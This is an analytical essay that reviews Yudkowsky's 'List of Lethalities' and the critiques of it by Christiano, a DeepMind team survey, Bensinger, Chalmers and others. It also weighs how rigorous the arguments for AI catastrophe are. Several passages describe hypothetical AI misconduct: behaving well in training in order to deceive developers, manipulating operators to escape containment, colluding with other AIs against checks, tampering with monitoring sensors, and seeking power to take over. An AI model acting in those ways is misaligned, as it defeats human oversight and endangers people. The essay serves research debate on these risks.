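| A | 1–9 | People can refuse to build dangerous AI, build only weak AI, or learn from their mistakes |
| B.1 | 10–15 | An AI that behaves well in safe training will behave well when it is powerful |
| B.2 | 16–24 | Training an AI towards the right goal will make it want that goal, or at least accept correction |
| B.3 | 25–33 | People can look inside an AI or check its plans before using them |
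| B.4 | 34–36 | People can play AIs off against one another or keep one safely contained |
| C | 37–43 | Researchers are making good progress and someone has a plan |

The list keeps some of the feel of the dialogues by opening Sections B and C with an interruption from an imagined optimist. In Section C, for example, the optimist concedes that there are some significant problems but says that a whole field is working on them.

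In item 5, a typical example, Yudkowsky responds to the proposal to avoid the danger by using AI only for some safe task. He replies that a sponge is very safe too, but having one won't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. This is an answer to one proposal, not a step towards the conclusion that everyone will die, so a reader who never found that proposal attractive can ignore it.

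The list is therefore harder to refute than a chain of premises. Carlsmith's argument no longer reaches its conclusion if someone disproves one of its premises, but a critic who showed that people could keep a powerful AI contained, contrary to item 36, would still have to answer most of the other items.

But not every item describes a separate way to die. Item 40 says that paying $5 million each to geniuses from other fields probably wouldn't produce good alignment research. If that's true, it rules out one possible remedy but wouldn't by itself kill anyone. Even some of the central technical items make limited claims. Yudkowsky wrote that item 10 was enough to defeat "a lot of naive proposals" and item 16 was enough to rule out whole categories of them. The defence that any one lethality would be enough to kill everyone therefore applies to only part of the list.

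### An argument inside the list

Some of the items do depend on one another. Items 3, 10, 12 and 13 look like four separate difficulties, but together they form much of an argument:

1. If an AI able to kill everyone is misaligned, nobody will be left to correct the mistake (item 3).
2. Developers must therefore train it to be aligned at a safe level of ability, and the alignment must survive the move to a dangerous level (item 10).
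3. That move is a drastic change, which gives the AI new options and probably new ways of thinking (item 12).
4. Many problems will therefore appear only after the move (item 13).
5. Some solutions will therefore get their first real test when failure is fatal.

The last step isn't in any of the four items, although it follows fairly naturally from them. The items also don't refer to one another by number, so a reader has to work out the connections.

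Item 10 depends heavily on item 3. Developers normally train an AI by letting it make mistakes and adjusting it afterwards. They could train a very powerful AI this way too if they could survive its mistakes. According to item 3, they could not, so they have to do all of this training on weaker systems.

Item 10 would be less worrying without item 12. Pilots who train in simulators usually cope well with real aircraft because the simulators are similar in the ways that matter. Yudkowsky claims that a much more intelligent AI differs from a weaker one in exactly those ways. For example, it might discover that it can persuade its operators to do almost anything, and good behaviour by a system without that ability wouldn't show how the stronger AI would behave. In item 12 he adds that a problem might come back after developers seem to have fixed it.

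In item 12, Yudkowsky claims only that problems at dangerous levels of capability "may fail to show up" at safe ones, but in item 13 he claims that many won't appear there naturally. To support the stronger claim, he uses the example of an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers. With no other information, he guesses that this problem would appear about halfway through the sequence of problems. If there were 20 problems, about ten would not yet have appeared when deception did. This guess about one problem's position doesn't show how many problems there are or how many would first appear when the AI was already dangerous.

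Yudkowsky considered whether researchers could produce the later problems early, in weaker systems, and practise on those. He thought they would have to predict all the important problems, recreate them accurately and find solutions that still work on the more powerful systems, which he said "sounds possibly kinda hard". This is much milder than the "can't" in item 10, but his argument needs both claims. Someone who thinks researchers could recreate most of the problems can accept items 3, 10 and 12 and still be fairly optimistic.

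The argument also assumes that somebody has to run a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky defends this in items 4 to 7. He expects that two years after the leading group gains the ability to destroy the world, five other groups will have it too, so the leaders can't just stop. They need a pivotal act, and he claims in item 7 that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform one. Soares thought Ngo disagreed on this point. Identifying it took several sessions of dialogue, but on the list it looks no more important than the items around it.

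Rejecting item 3 would also have a much larger effect than rejecting item 36. If developers could recover from the first serious failure of a very powerful AI, items 10, 12 and 13 would describe ordinary engineering problems. Yudkowsky stressed the importance of item 3, writing that practically all of the real lethality comes from the need to succeed on the first critical try, but he did not say which other items depended on it.

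### What the list claims

Yudkowsky didn't claim that alignment is impossible. He imagined receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that really work, and thought people could then probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared this to an improvement in neural networks. For decades, most networks used a function called a sigmoid, which weakens the signal they learn from as it passes back through many layers. Researchers later found that a much simpler function worked better:

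ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)

The solution was easy to use once someone had found it. Yudkowsky feared that people would build the first dangerous AI with the equivalent of sigmoids because they wouldn't have time to discover anything better. He thought they would work it out if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but he claimed they weren't on course to do so in the time they had and on the first critical try.

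He also set a very low standard for success. He would accept an AGI that could perform a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He didn't require a proof of safety or an AI with perfect human values. His pessimism therefore extends to rough alignment, so someone who thinks rough alignment is achievable but perfect alignment is unrealistic disagrees with him.

Yudkowsky gave no individual item a probability. In the preliminary points, he suggested that an AGI built with current techniques would kill everyone with a probability of roughly 1, but he didn't say how much any item contributes to this. He avoided the errors that come from multiplying many uncertain numbers, but readers can't change one number and see how much the conclusion changes, as they could with Carlsmith's premises.

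The list is also not a complete argument for someone new to the subject. Yudkowsky assumed that his readers already accepted orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and told anyone who didn't to find a different introduction. Bensinger's later restatements were partly an attempt to provide one.

Readers could agree with the whole list and still not learn what Yudkowsky most wanted to teach. He wrote in item 41 that agreement wouldn't make anyone a leading alignment researcher, because that required the ability to write such a list without prompting. He had described the same difficulty with homework exercises in the dialogues. He also wrote in item 41 that some of his analysis was certain to be wrong, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction, and that finding and fixing the mistakes would take the same ability.

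## How other researchers received the list

Two weeks after Yudkowsky published his list, Christiano answered it in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which he described as "written in the same rambling style". He listed 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement.

Christiano agrees with many of the claims an outsider would find most alarming. He thinks AI systems could take over in an abrupt coup that people have little chance to resist. He expects years, or possibly months, between AI having a large effect on the world and the world becoming unrecognisable. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and COVID-19 made him less confident.

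He also accepts several of the technical difficulties. He doubts that anyone could write down a reward that would be safe for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to pursue as hard as possible. He thinks that past some level of ability, an AI with almost any motive would behave well in training to preserve its influence. He also thinks no current alignment plan is very likely to work without a lot of revision.

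### One critical try and the practice before it

Christiano accepts item 3, the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. His first disagreement is with a much stronger claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. He thinks Yudkowsky often slides from the first claim to the second.

Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they can't answer, and standards for interpretability (understanding what goes on inside an AI) that they can't yet meet. Christiano thinks they can learn a great deal from working on these. He worries that nothing forces a company to finish this work before building AGI, or shows it clearly which toy model resembles the real danger. He thinks this lack of pressure and clear feedback makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but affects the science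 much less.

Christiano makes a related objection to item 13, where Yudkowsky uses a deceptive AI as an example of a problem that could prevent people from noticing later ones. Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies regardless of the later problems, but if they succeed, they can go on to study those problems. This reply is good only if there is enough time left to do so, and Yudkowsky expects very little.

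The accusation that Yudkowsky slides between two claims is only partly fair, because he did consider producing the later problems early and practising on them, and thought this sounded hard. The forum user lc, who mostly sides with Christiano, says in *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* that Christiano missed this.

Yudkowsky later clarified his position in a comment on a review of Christiano's reply. He denied that theory alone could solve alignment. He said that guessing how to align a powerful AI would remain impossibly hard even with some practice on weak, safe ones, and that humanity should back off and make people more intelligent before trying. So he thinks experiments can teach people something, but far too little.

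Another commenter suggested a position between the two. Good experiments might prevent all the embarrassing failures, but a fatal surprise could still appear once AI became dangerous. The risk would depend on how many such surprises there are, and on how long people have to run dangerous systems before AI assistants finish solving alignment.

### Which hopes the list answers

Yudkowsky wrote the items to contradict false hopes, and Christiano thinks he chose weak hopes to contradict. Christiano wrote that the list doesn't engage meaningfully with "the most serious hopes about how to solve the alignment problem". He granted that this may not have been the list's purpose, but said the omission matters to anyone who wants to use the list to judge how likely disaster is, or who complains, as Yudkowsky did, that nobody else has written one.

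In item 11, Yudkowsky dismisses the idea of training an AI on millions of cheap, safe tasks and then having it do something as difficult as building nanotechnology. Christiano expects early powerful AI to work differently, learning many smaller tasks that give quick feedback and then combining those skills in large projects that involve many people at first and become more automated over time. As the survey below shows, Rohin Shah's team at DeepMind also had trouble recognizing its own plans in some of the items.

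The mismatch is clearer in item 35, where Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs could act as one, so people can't keep themselves safe by playing them off against each other. Christiano replied that realistic proposals don't depend on the AIs wanting to oppose one another, because developers would keep training until they found an AI that was good at raising compelling objections to another AI's plans. He added that he might be misreading the item, and that Yudkowsky may have been answering random things people say on the internet. A newcomer would probably have even more trouble telling which proposal the item was meant to refute.

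Christiano also questioned how much anyone can conclude from refuting a particular proposal. A researcher who works on interpretability is betting that some version of it will help, possibly one nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky often objects to one version, such as training an AI against the tools used to inspect it, but to dismiss the whole project he would need an objection that future researchers couldn't get around by changing the details. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is suitably open-minded about the unknown ways an AI might cause trouble, but much less so about unknown ideas for preventing it.

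The pessimists have an answer to this. The review of Christiano's reply mentions an argument the reviewer remembered from Yudkowsky but couldn't locate. If engineers overlook something important about a rocket, the mistake is much more likely to make it explode than to improve its fuel efficiency. Unknown factors therefore hurt people who are aiming at a narrow target. This is a reasonable defence of treating the two kinds of unknown differently, but it has less force if the engineers can find their oversights in test flights, as Christiano expects.

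### Loose reasoning about generalisation

Yudkowsky's main fear is that an AI's good behaviour in safe conditions won't carry over to dangerous ones, so many items on the list depend on generalisation, which is how an AI behaves in situations that differ from those it trained on. Christiano thinks many of the list's points about generalisation are roughly right, but "way too sloppy to reach reasonable conclusions after several steps of inference".

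Almost everyone in the field would accept that an AI may behave differently when it is more powerful. But this doesn't settle how differently it will behave, how suddenly the change will come or whether more training could correct it, and one has to know all of these to conclude that disaster is nearly certain.

Christiano applies this to items 10 and 12, in which alignment has to survive a drastic move from low intelligence to high. He doesn't think any foreseeable way of building AI would require such a leap, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. One commenter agreed about the training but wasn't reassured, because they thought the change that matters is from cooperating with people to betraying them. An AI would probably make that change only when it was confident of winning, so its developers would have no earlier examples of betrayal to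 train on, however gradually its intelligence had increased.

Christiano also dislikes Yudkowsky's comparison of AI training with evolution. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison because developers, like breeders, can choose what to select for. If humans had been bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely have those traits across the current range of human behaviour. He thinks careful breeding might stop working only far beyond current human abilities.

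Yudkowsky answered one disagreement of this kind in the comments. Christiano had given something like a 50% chance that imitating human thought would be a competitive way to train transformative AI, whereas Yudkowsky seemed fairly sure that it wouldn't work. Yudkowsky agreed that people could train powerful systems this way, but said that, in the limit, the training would produce a system that itself optimises for something and works out how to imitate people. Christiano replied that the important question was whether such a misaligned system would appear before or after AI became superhuman, and invited Yudkowsky to make predictions about it. Knowing what happens in the limit doesn't help people decide whether they can safely use the next few generations of AI for alignment research.

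Christiano's complaint that errors build up over several steps is awkward for the pessimists because it suggests that their case for disaster has more steps than they admit. He makes this explicit when discussing whether AIs could keep one another in check. Yudkowsky's argument requires both that AIs will cooperate with one another and that the activities people could train them to perform won't work as checks. Christiano calls this "a conjunction that fails if either step fails", and says that Yudkowsky obscures it by switching between the two claims.

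### Hopes can be disjunctive too

Several of the hopes Christiano defends, such as people checking plans AI proposes, aren't central to his own approach. He includes them because "alignment hopes, like alignment concerns, can be disjunctive", meaning that any one of them could be enough. He thinks this is even truer of hopes, because people will certainly be trying to solve alignment, whereas an AI trying to cause trouble exists only if people have already failed at a significant part of it. His research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he thinks easier cases contribute a lot to the chance of survival.

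Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose there are five hopes, each with a 15% chance of being enough. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

Now suppose that none of them works if AI abilities jump suddenly, which has a 50% chance of happening, and that each has a 30% chance otherwise. Each hope still has a 15% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to

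0.5 × (1 − 0.7⁵) ≈ 42%

If all five hopes would succeed or fail together, the chance of success is only 15%. So a pessimist only has to show that the hopes share a weakness, not that each is nearly worthless. The list's main candidate for that weakness is the need to succeed on the first critical try. A month later, Soares described ruin as disjunctive, because he thought many things had to go right together to avoid it. He would probably have denied that any one of these hopes was enough.

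Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody should pick one way alignment might happen to be easy and then plan as if it were true. He also doesn't think having several such hopes is a reason to relax.

### Christiano's verdict on Yudkowsky

Christiano ended by saying that, overall, Yudkowsky raised many good considerations with fairly clear arguments, but offered little new evidence and made assertions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He thought people who found Yudkowsky's views important should understand the arguments well enough to write them down for others to examine, since Yudkowsky might not have the energy to do it himself.

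Christiano doubted that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test, which requires describing an opponent's view well enough to be mistaken for someone who holds it. He also thought that anyone who looked closely at one of the key points would soon reach details Yudkowsky couldn't easily defend to "a smart disinterested audience".

Yudkowsky might answer that his confidence comes from decades of thinking about the subject, which he can't fully put into words. Christiano argued that if the past 20 years supported these intuitions, they should help Yudkowsky predict things better than people without them, and he offered to make competing predictions. If the intuitions came from reasoning instead, he said, Yudkowsky should be able to produce it. Two mathematicians may have opposite hunches about a theorem, both based on long experience with similar ones, but they settle the matter with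 a proof.

The final disagreement was about item 41. Yudkowsky had written that, because he was still the one writing such a list after 21 years, "humanity still has only one gamepiece that can do that". Christiano replied that his own organisation's report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to tell people what it knows) already described at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly 20 technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of the ten were on both lists. One of the ten is that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, in ways they wouldn't recognise even after studying its plans for a very long time.

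Christiano's own list is open to some of the same criticism. He often calls Yudkowsky overconfident without arguing for a different probability, and readers can't check his claims about what most research fields are like. But he usually makes weaker claims, which need less argument. For example, he says that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is and that it may well be very hard.

### The DeepMind survey

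Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated each of the 43 items as "agree", "mostly agree", "unclear", "mostly disagree" or "disagree". They published the results anonymously in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Vika (2022), in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, a collection of the team's posts, dates the survey to 12 August. The table shows the items that drew the most agreement and the most disagreement.

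| Item | Claim | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI won't stop at human ability or learn only as fast as humans | Most agreement |
| 2 | A sufficiently capable unaligned AI could easily take over | Most agreement |
| 8 | Skills learned for wanted tasks also work on unwanted ones | Most agreement |
| 14 | Some problems may first appear only in dangerous conditions | Most agreement |
| 16 | Training an AI on a goal doesn't make it pursue that goal internally | Most agreement |
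| 18 | There is no reliable measure of whether an output is aligned | Most agreement |
| 23 | Accepting correction conflicts with planning towards outcomes | Most agreement |
| 28 | A powerful AI will search options that people can't foresee | Most agreement |
| 36 | People can contain only fairly weak AI, because its operators can be manipulated | Most agreement |
| 6 | Somebody must use AI for a pivotal act | Most disagreement |
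| 24 | People confuse two approaches to alignment that fail for different reasons | Most disagreement |
| 39 | Yudkowsky doesn't know how to train others to notice lethal difficulties | Most disagreement |
| 42 | A world that survives would probably have a plan by now | Most disagreement |

The team called another 16 items its most controversial. These included items on whether the world could agree not to build AGI (item 4) and whether a weak AI could perform a pivotal act (item 7). Two items from Section C, about the state of the field, were among the most rejected, and none were among the most accepted.

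The team accepted a surprising number of the technical difficulties but kept working on alignment, partly because members could agree with an item without accepting what Yudkowsky concluded from it. Two members mostly agreed with item 3 but called it misleading and pointed to Christiano's first objection. Members mostly agreed with item 26 that discovering an AI's plan to kill everyone wouldn't by itself allow people to build a safe AI. But one said the discovery would "massively" change people's position, because it would transform discussion of the risk among researchers, companies and governments.

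The survey's organisers recognised this problem and wrote that they should have collected two scores for each item, one for whether the statement is true and another for what it implies about the risk. Carlsmith's questionnaire didn't need a second score, since a reviewer who doubled the probability of a premise also doubled the overall probability of catastrophe. A rating of "mostly agree" on item 26 can't be converted into an overall probability in this way.

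Some members added the missing connections between items, which turned parts of the list back into a chain of conditional claims. One agreed with item 5, that building only weak AI isn't enough, "assuming #4". In comments on items 8 and 9, members agreed on the condition that item 5 was true. Others agreed that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act, but only if a pivotal act had to be a single dramatic action.

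Readers can't use the ratings to reconstruct any one person's views, though. The team sorted the answers to each item from "agree" to "disagree", so a column mixes answers from different people. This protected the respondents' anonymity, but it means nobody can check whether those who rejected the pivotal act were also those who thought nations might cooperate. Carlsmith's published reviews made that kind of comparison easy. Some respondents rated Yudkowsky's original items, while others rated one- or two-sentence summaries. There were only eight respondents, all volunteers from a single company, so the results are a poor guide to what the field thought.

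The survey was more successful at finding disagreements. The team drew up seven questions from the controversial items, such as how powerful a system must be to save the world, and whether AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes good at advanced deception. It also listed possible changes to its work, including better monitoring of AI capabilities. The person who ran the survey later commented that the team was now working on basically all of these changes. They had hoped other groups would repeat the survey, preferably with the two separate ratings, but none seemed to have done so.

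### How usable readers found it

Alex Lawsen, who says he isn't an alignment researcher, tried something similar alone. In *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'* (Lawsen, 2022), he recorded short reactions while reading, before adjusting them for what he thought the field believed. He hoped mainly to encourage others to do the same. The numbered items make this easy, because a reader can respond to one without judging the rest.

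Other people had kept their objections to themselves. One commenter on Christiano's reply had privately written a list of disagreements and was happy that it overlapped with Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, and whether people had been afraid to disagree until Christiano did. A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment gave reasons of that sort, including a fear of looking like a self-impressed newcomer and an expectation that someone more established would write a better rebuttal. A curator at LessWrong, the forum that hosted the discussion, welcomed Christiano's reply partly because Yudkowsky's views weren't a consensus and had been getting so much of the attention.

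Some critics disagreed with the list in ways that an item-by-item response could not address, much as Soares had with Carlsmith's report. One wrote that Yudkowsky had a deeply mistaken picture of how learning produces values, and saw little use in writing up individual disagreements as Christiano had done. Another, reviewing the list later, thought that calling it overconfident was too generous because Yudkowsky was asking the wrong questions. This reviewer advised new researchers not to spend much time studying it.

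LessWrong users reassess older posts each year, and the review of 2022 posts included Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. One reviewer, in a comment reproduced with the post, said that most people working on the problem were closer to Christiano's beliefs than to Yudkowsky's. The reviewer still sent the post to people who had got the idea from social media that a united "safety" camp was arguing with optimists. The reviewer also thought that stating one's beliefs point by point could be useful even without much justification.

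A longer review from December 2023 agreed with Yudkowsky on many of the technical questions but agreed with Christiano that Yudkowsky was overconfident. It traced the disagreements mainly to three questions: how suddenly AI will improve, whether people can align it by extending existing methods, and which kinds of argument deserve trust. The reviewer thought the first of these alone affected at least five of the numbered disagreements. The reviewer also found Christiano's reply hard to follow in places because it often answered Yudkowsky's claims without restating them. Readers therefore have to compare two long lists and work out for themselves which points depend on each other.

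### Regrading it in 2026

By 2026 people were also using the list as a historical reference point. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a detailed survey of alignment research, takes the list as its baseline and concentrates on progress in the previous four or five years. One reader commented that the survey helped reconcile the list's "stark pessimism" with the features of current AI that make people cautiously optimistic.

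In April that year, lc went through the items again in *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, paying particular attention to any that seemed to imply something about existing models. lc still agreed with most of them. The main complaint was that the list relied too heavily on phrases like "sufficiently powerful" and "dangerous level of intelligence". If Yudkowsky doesn't say how powerful is sufficient, no observation of a current model can show that he is wrong.

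The dispute over item 8 shows how hard the list was to grade. Yudkowsky had written that skills learned for wanted tasks "readily generalize" to unwanted ones, and the DeepMind team had strongly agreed. lc called this wrong in the way that matters, because companies were spending billions to train particular skills, and their models improved much faster at those skills than at others. A commenter answered that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers, and that the work AI did best, including AI research, was what a cautious person would want it to be bad at. They disagreed partly about the facts of training and partly about how much generalization counts as "readily".

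lc reported Yudkowsky's usual defence, that he can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. Other people had predicted the path quite well, lc replied, and had cited those predictions when disagreeing with him. In 2022, for example, Christiano had described AI learning from many short tasks and then working closely with people on larger projects. Another commenter thought lc exaggerated the gap between the two men's records. This commenter recalled Christiano losing a bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said that he now gave only a 40% chance to the kind of gradual takeoff he had once expected.

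Yudkowsky had made at least one testable claim. In September 2022 he opened a question on the prediction site Manifold about whether, by the end of 2026, people would find a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science researchers in 2006. According to a commenter, his bets lowered the market's probability to 25%. lc had wanted a prediction like this to grade, because Yudkowsky hadn't specified in the list's items on interpretability how much understanding he thought people would never reach.

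One commenter doubted that steady progress so far was evidence against Yudkowsky. The commenter compared the danger from AI to ReLU, a function Yudkowsky had used to illustrate a simple idea found late. ReLU is zero for every negative input and then rises. If AI starts at −50 and improves by one unit a month, the danger stays at zero for 50 months and then starts rising. Four years of safe, gradual improvement would therefore look the same whether or not the danger was about to begin.

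## Is the list a rigorous statement of the case?

In spring 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical source for the argument for AGI ruin, "preferably laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) had already turned an argument by the statistician I. J. Good into explicit premises. They were that people will build AI as intelligent as a human, that this will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this in turn will lead to AI far beyond us. He added "absent defeaters" to each premise, meaning that it holds unless something like a war or a deliberate ban prevents it.

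Yudkowsky answered the request by pointing to lists of considerations. Chalmers replied that he saw plenty of relevant points but "no clear central chain of reasoning", and eventually suggested a structure himself. JonathanErhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, reported the exchange and thought they had partly talked past each other, because Chalmers was asking how the points fitted together while Yudkowsky kept giving him more.

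Bensinger told Chalmers that the real reasons amounted to a probabilistic update on many lines of evidence, not a deductive argument, and that they "can be hard to accurately draw out". He still offered some premises to help organise the discussion.

If Bensinger is right, a list may describe the pessimists' thinking more accurately than a proof would. Chalmers could still reasonably ask whether anyone had stated the case carefully enough for him to check it.

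### Five tests

An argument can be rigorous and wrong, or careless and right. Rigour mainly makes mistakes easier to find. A rigorous statement of the case for AI catastrophe should pass five tests:

- The author defines the important terms.
- The author marks which claims follow from which.
- A reader can deny one premise at a time and see what happens to the conclusion.
- Each premise has support.
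- The author says how strong the conclusion is.

| Test | The 2022 list | The Carlsmith report |
|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | Some, but "sufficiently powerful" is vague | Most, but "disempowerment" is vague |
| Marked inferences | Few | Clear between premises, less clear within the case for each |
| Premises a reader can deny singly | Yes, but the effect on the conclusion is unclear | Yes, and the effect is easy to calculate |
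| Support | Ranges from worked examples to assertion | A long discussion of each premise, with one disputed idea behind two of them |
| Strength of conclusion | Everyone dies, with a probability of roughly 1 | About 5%, later above 10% without a new breakdown |

Yudkowsky defined some of his terms. In item 3, in the version on MIRI's site, he calls a level of intelligence "dangerous" if an unaligned AI at that level would kill everybody. One of his examples is an AI that can design molecular machines, get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to put the ingredients together. By this definition, it is almost trivially true that nobody gets a second try after running an unaligned AI at a dangerous level. People can still debate how much developers can learn before they reach that level, which is why Christiano could accept item 3 and reject much of what Yudkowsky concluded from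 it.

The support for the items varies a lot. Yudkowsky backs his claim that human ability is not a ceiling by pointing out that AlphaZero passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, which is good evidence, at least about Go. His claim that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act rests largely on the fact that nobody has named such an act, and he says people have looked. A failed search is evidence too, but its strength depends on how many people searched and how hard they tried, which he doesn't specify.

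Carlsmith's report does better on most of the tests, but some of its most important reasoning takes place inside the premises, where the numbering doesn't help. David Thorstad, the least worried of Carlsmith's reviewers, examined this reasoning in a later paper. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual support for two premises, that alignment is hard and that deployed AIs will seek power, depends on instrumental convergence. He thinks people use that name for claims of very different strength:

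1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
3. They would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Carlsmith's argument depends on the claim about permanent disempowerment. Showing that AIs will be somewhat misaligned doesn't establish that claim, since an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned too.

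Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a much more powerful AI would do. Bensinger had already pointed out that an AI could understand human values without sharing them, so a model can give the right answer whether or not it shares those values. Thorstad's distinction between the three claims is more useful than his experiment, because it identifies a step that Carlsmith's premises don't state separately.

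### Bensinger's five premises

Bensinger's argument is about "STEM-level AGI", which he defines as AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do. In shortened form, his premises are:

1. As a strong default, STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake will want to kill all humans if they can.
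2. As a strong default, STEM-level AGIs won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. As a strong default, developers will scale up early STEM-level AGIs until they understand their situation and are able to kill all humans.
4. If there will very likely be no breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination before STEM-level AGI, then, given premises 1 to 3, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.
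5. There will very likely be no such breakthroughs in time.

The conclusion is that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans. "Early" means within five years of when a developer first correctly recognises that it could build such a system within a year. The defaults apply only if there are no breakthroughs.

Anyone who accepts all five premises has to accept the conclusion, but only because premise 4 asserts that the other premises are enough. Bensinger saw that a critic could accept premises 1 to 3 as strong defaults and still deny that together they make ruin very likely.

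Suppose a strong default has a 90% chance of holding, and there is a 90% chance of no breakthroughs. If each figure already takes the others into account, the chance that everything holds is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

Few people would call 66% "very likely". A total of 90% would require about 97.4% for each stage. But the 66% is a minimum because, as Bensinger points out, AI might kill everyone even after a breakthrough. It is also a staged estimate, so Soares could object to it for the same reasons he objected to Carlsmith's.

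Bensinger suggested he could answer the critic by switching to a probabilistic argument or by stipulating that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. The stipulation makes premises 1 to 3 harder to establish, since ordinary evidence that something usually happens may no longer be enough. Apart from this, he thought premise 4 was "fairly obvious at a glance".

Commenters did find specific premises to dispute. One said that an AI indifferent to humans wouldn't want to kill them unless it was confident it could replace all the human industry that kept it running. Another accepted that AIs would steer towards outcomes but doubted that each would have a single coherent goal. An AI's preferences might be incomplete, so that for some pairs of outcomes it neither preferred one nor considered them equally good. This commenter thought that such an AI could still be frightening,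 but that nobody could predict that it would push very hard in any direction.

Others asked what "STEM-level" meant, and whether Bensinger was comparing AI to an average person or to all of humanity. He said he was comparing it to a scientist who makes a variety of original contributions to a hard science. That standard is much easier to test for than "basic mental machinery".

### Where the sources ran out

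Chalmers also asked where MIRI had made its standard case for each premise, especially 1, 2 and 5. Bensinger collected sources and placed every item from 1 to 33 on Yudkowsky's 2022 list under one of the first three premises. Twenty-eight of them support premise 2, which is about how hard it is to give an AI safe goals. The list therefore works fairly well as detailed support for one premise.

Bensinger cites none of the numbered items to support his claim that STEM-level AGIs will pursue goals by default. His case for premise 1 begins with this claim, because an AI that doesn't steer towards any outcome has no use for power. He wrote that he was "not aware of a good resource" that fully captured MIRI's view of it.

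Bensinger's own first reason was that steering towards outcomes is a simple idea and an obvious way to do very hard things. He also argued that evolution produced creatures with goals even though it selected only for solutions to local problems, such as avoiding poisonous berries. Finally, he expected people to want AI to do new science, and he doubted that a system could do this efficiently without focus and strategy.

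He also argued that having a goal requires less than people think. The goal doesn't have to be stable, and an AI can have several at once. Several AIs might also pursue a goal together that none of them has alone. This makes it easier to believe that AIs will have goals, but harder to believe that they will kill everyone for resources, since an AI with many shifting goals has less obvious reason to do that than an AI with one fixed goal. Thorstad, for example, wants money but refuses to rob a bank because he also wants other things.

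There were gaps besides goal pursuit. Bensinger said MIRI had never written a canonical account of why STEM-level AGI would be so powerful, or a centralised argument for premise 5. On premise 5, he explained that MIRI was more interested in changing the situation than in describing it. That is a good reason to spend time elsewhere, but Chalmers still lacked a full case for one of the premises he had asked about. Bensinger also published the argument without waiting for his colleagues to endorse it, so it wasn't an official MIRI statement.

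### The ten basic reasons

In his other restatement, the ten-point essay for MIRI, Bensinger avoids the question of whether AIs have goals and argues that the danger lies in plans. He thinks a plan chosen at random from all those that would succeed at some superhumanly ambitious task, such as building fast-running software copies of human brains, would very probably kill everyone if carried out. His reason is that such plans tend to include gathering resources and removing threats.

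To apply this to real AI, he needs his next claim, that current methods will produce something more like a random plan than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. He concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. So the doubt about goals becomes a doubt about how closely an AI's plans will resemble random ones. Training on human writing might make them more humanlike, but Bensinger replies that a system doesn't have to be a human to model humans, just as it doesn't have to be a cloud to model clouds. He shows that a good imitator could be very unlike a person inside, but not how likely that is, or that its plans would be deadly.

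JonathanErhardt's 16-step reconstruction has the same difficulty. He argues that most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, and that gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, is an unreliable way to choose one. He concludes that people will most likely give an AI a hostile one. But an unreliable method may still be much better than random choice, just as an archer who usually misses the bullseye hits the target far more often than someone who shoots in a random direction. JonathanErhardt warned that not all of his arguments were deductively valid, and his numbered steps make this gap easy to find.

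In his remaining reasons, Bensinger says he expects AGI within decades and possibly within five years. He notes that robust software has almost always lagged far behind software that isn't robust, and that developers can't train an AI on real examples of it killing people. He tied one reason to a specific date, writing that the world wasn't taking the problem seriously "as of April 2023".

Bensinger said that not all ten reasons had to be true and that each difficulty seemed solvable individually, but that the combination worried him. His argument differs in kind from that of Yudkowsky, who thinks that each lethality is on course to defeat humanity. Refuting one of Bensinger's reasons should make a reader somewhat less worried, but he doesn't say how much less. He also marks his inferences less well in the ten reasons than in his five premises.

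### Can a case be good without being deductive?

Many good scientific arguments have no chain of premises. Matching coastlines, fossil animals and rocks in Africa and South America led geologists to believe that continents move, and magnetic patterns in the sea floor later persuaded many of the doubters. No single observation proved the theory, and anyone who insisted on a deductive argument would have missed how strong the evidence was. Historians argue similarly about why an empire fell.

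Probability theory explains why this works. If the pieces of evidence are independent, each one multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ × …

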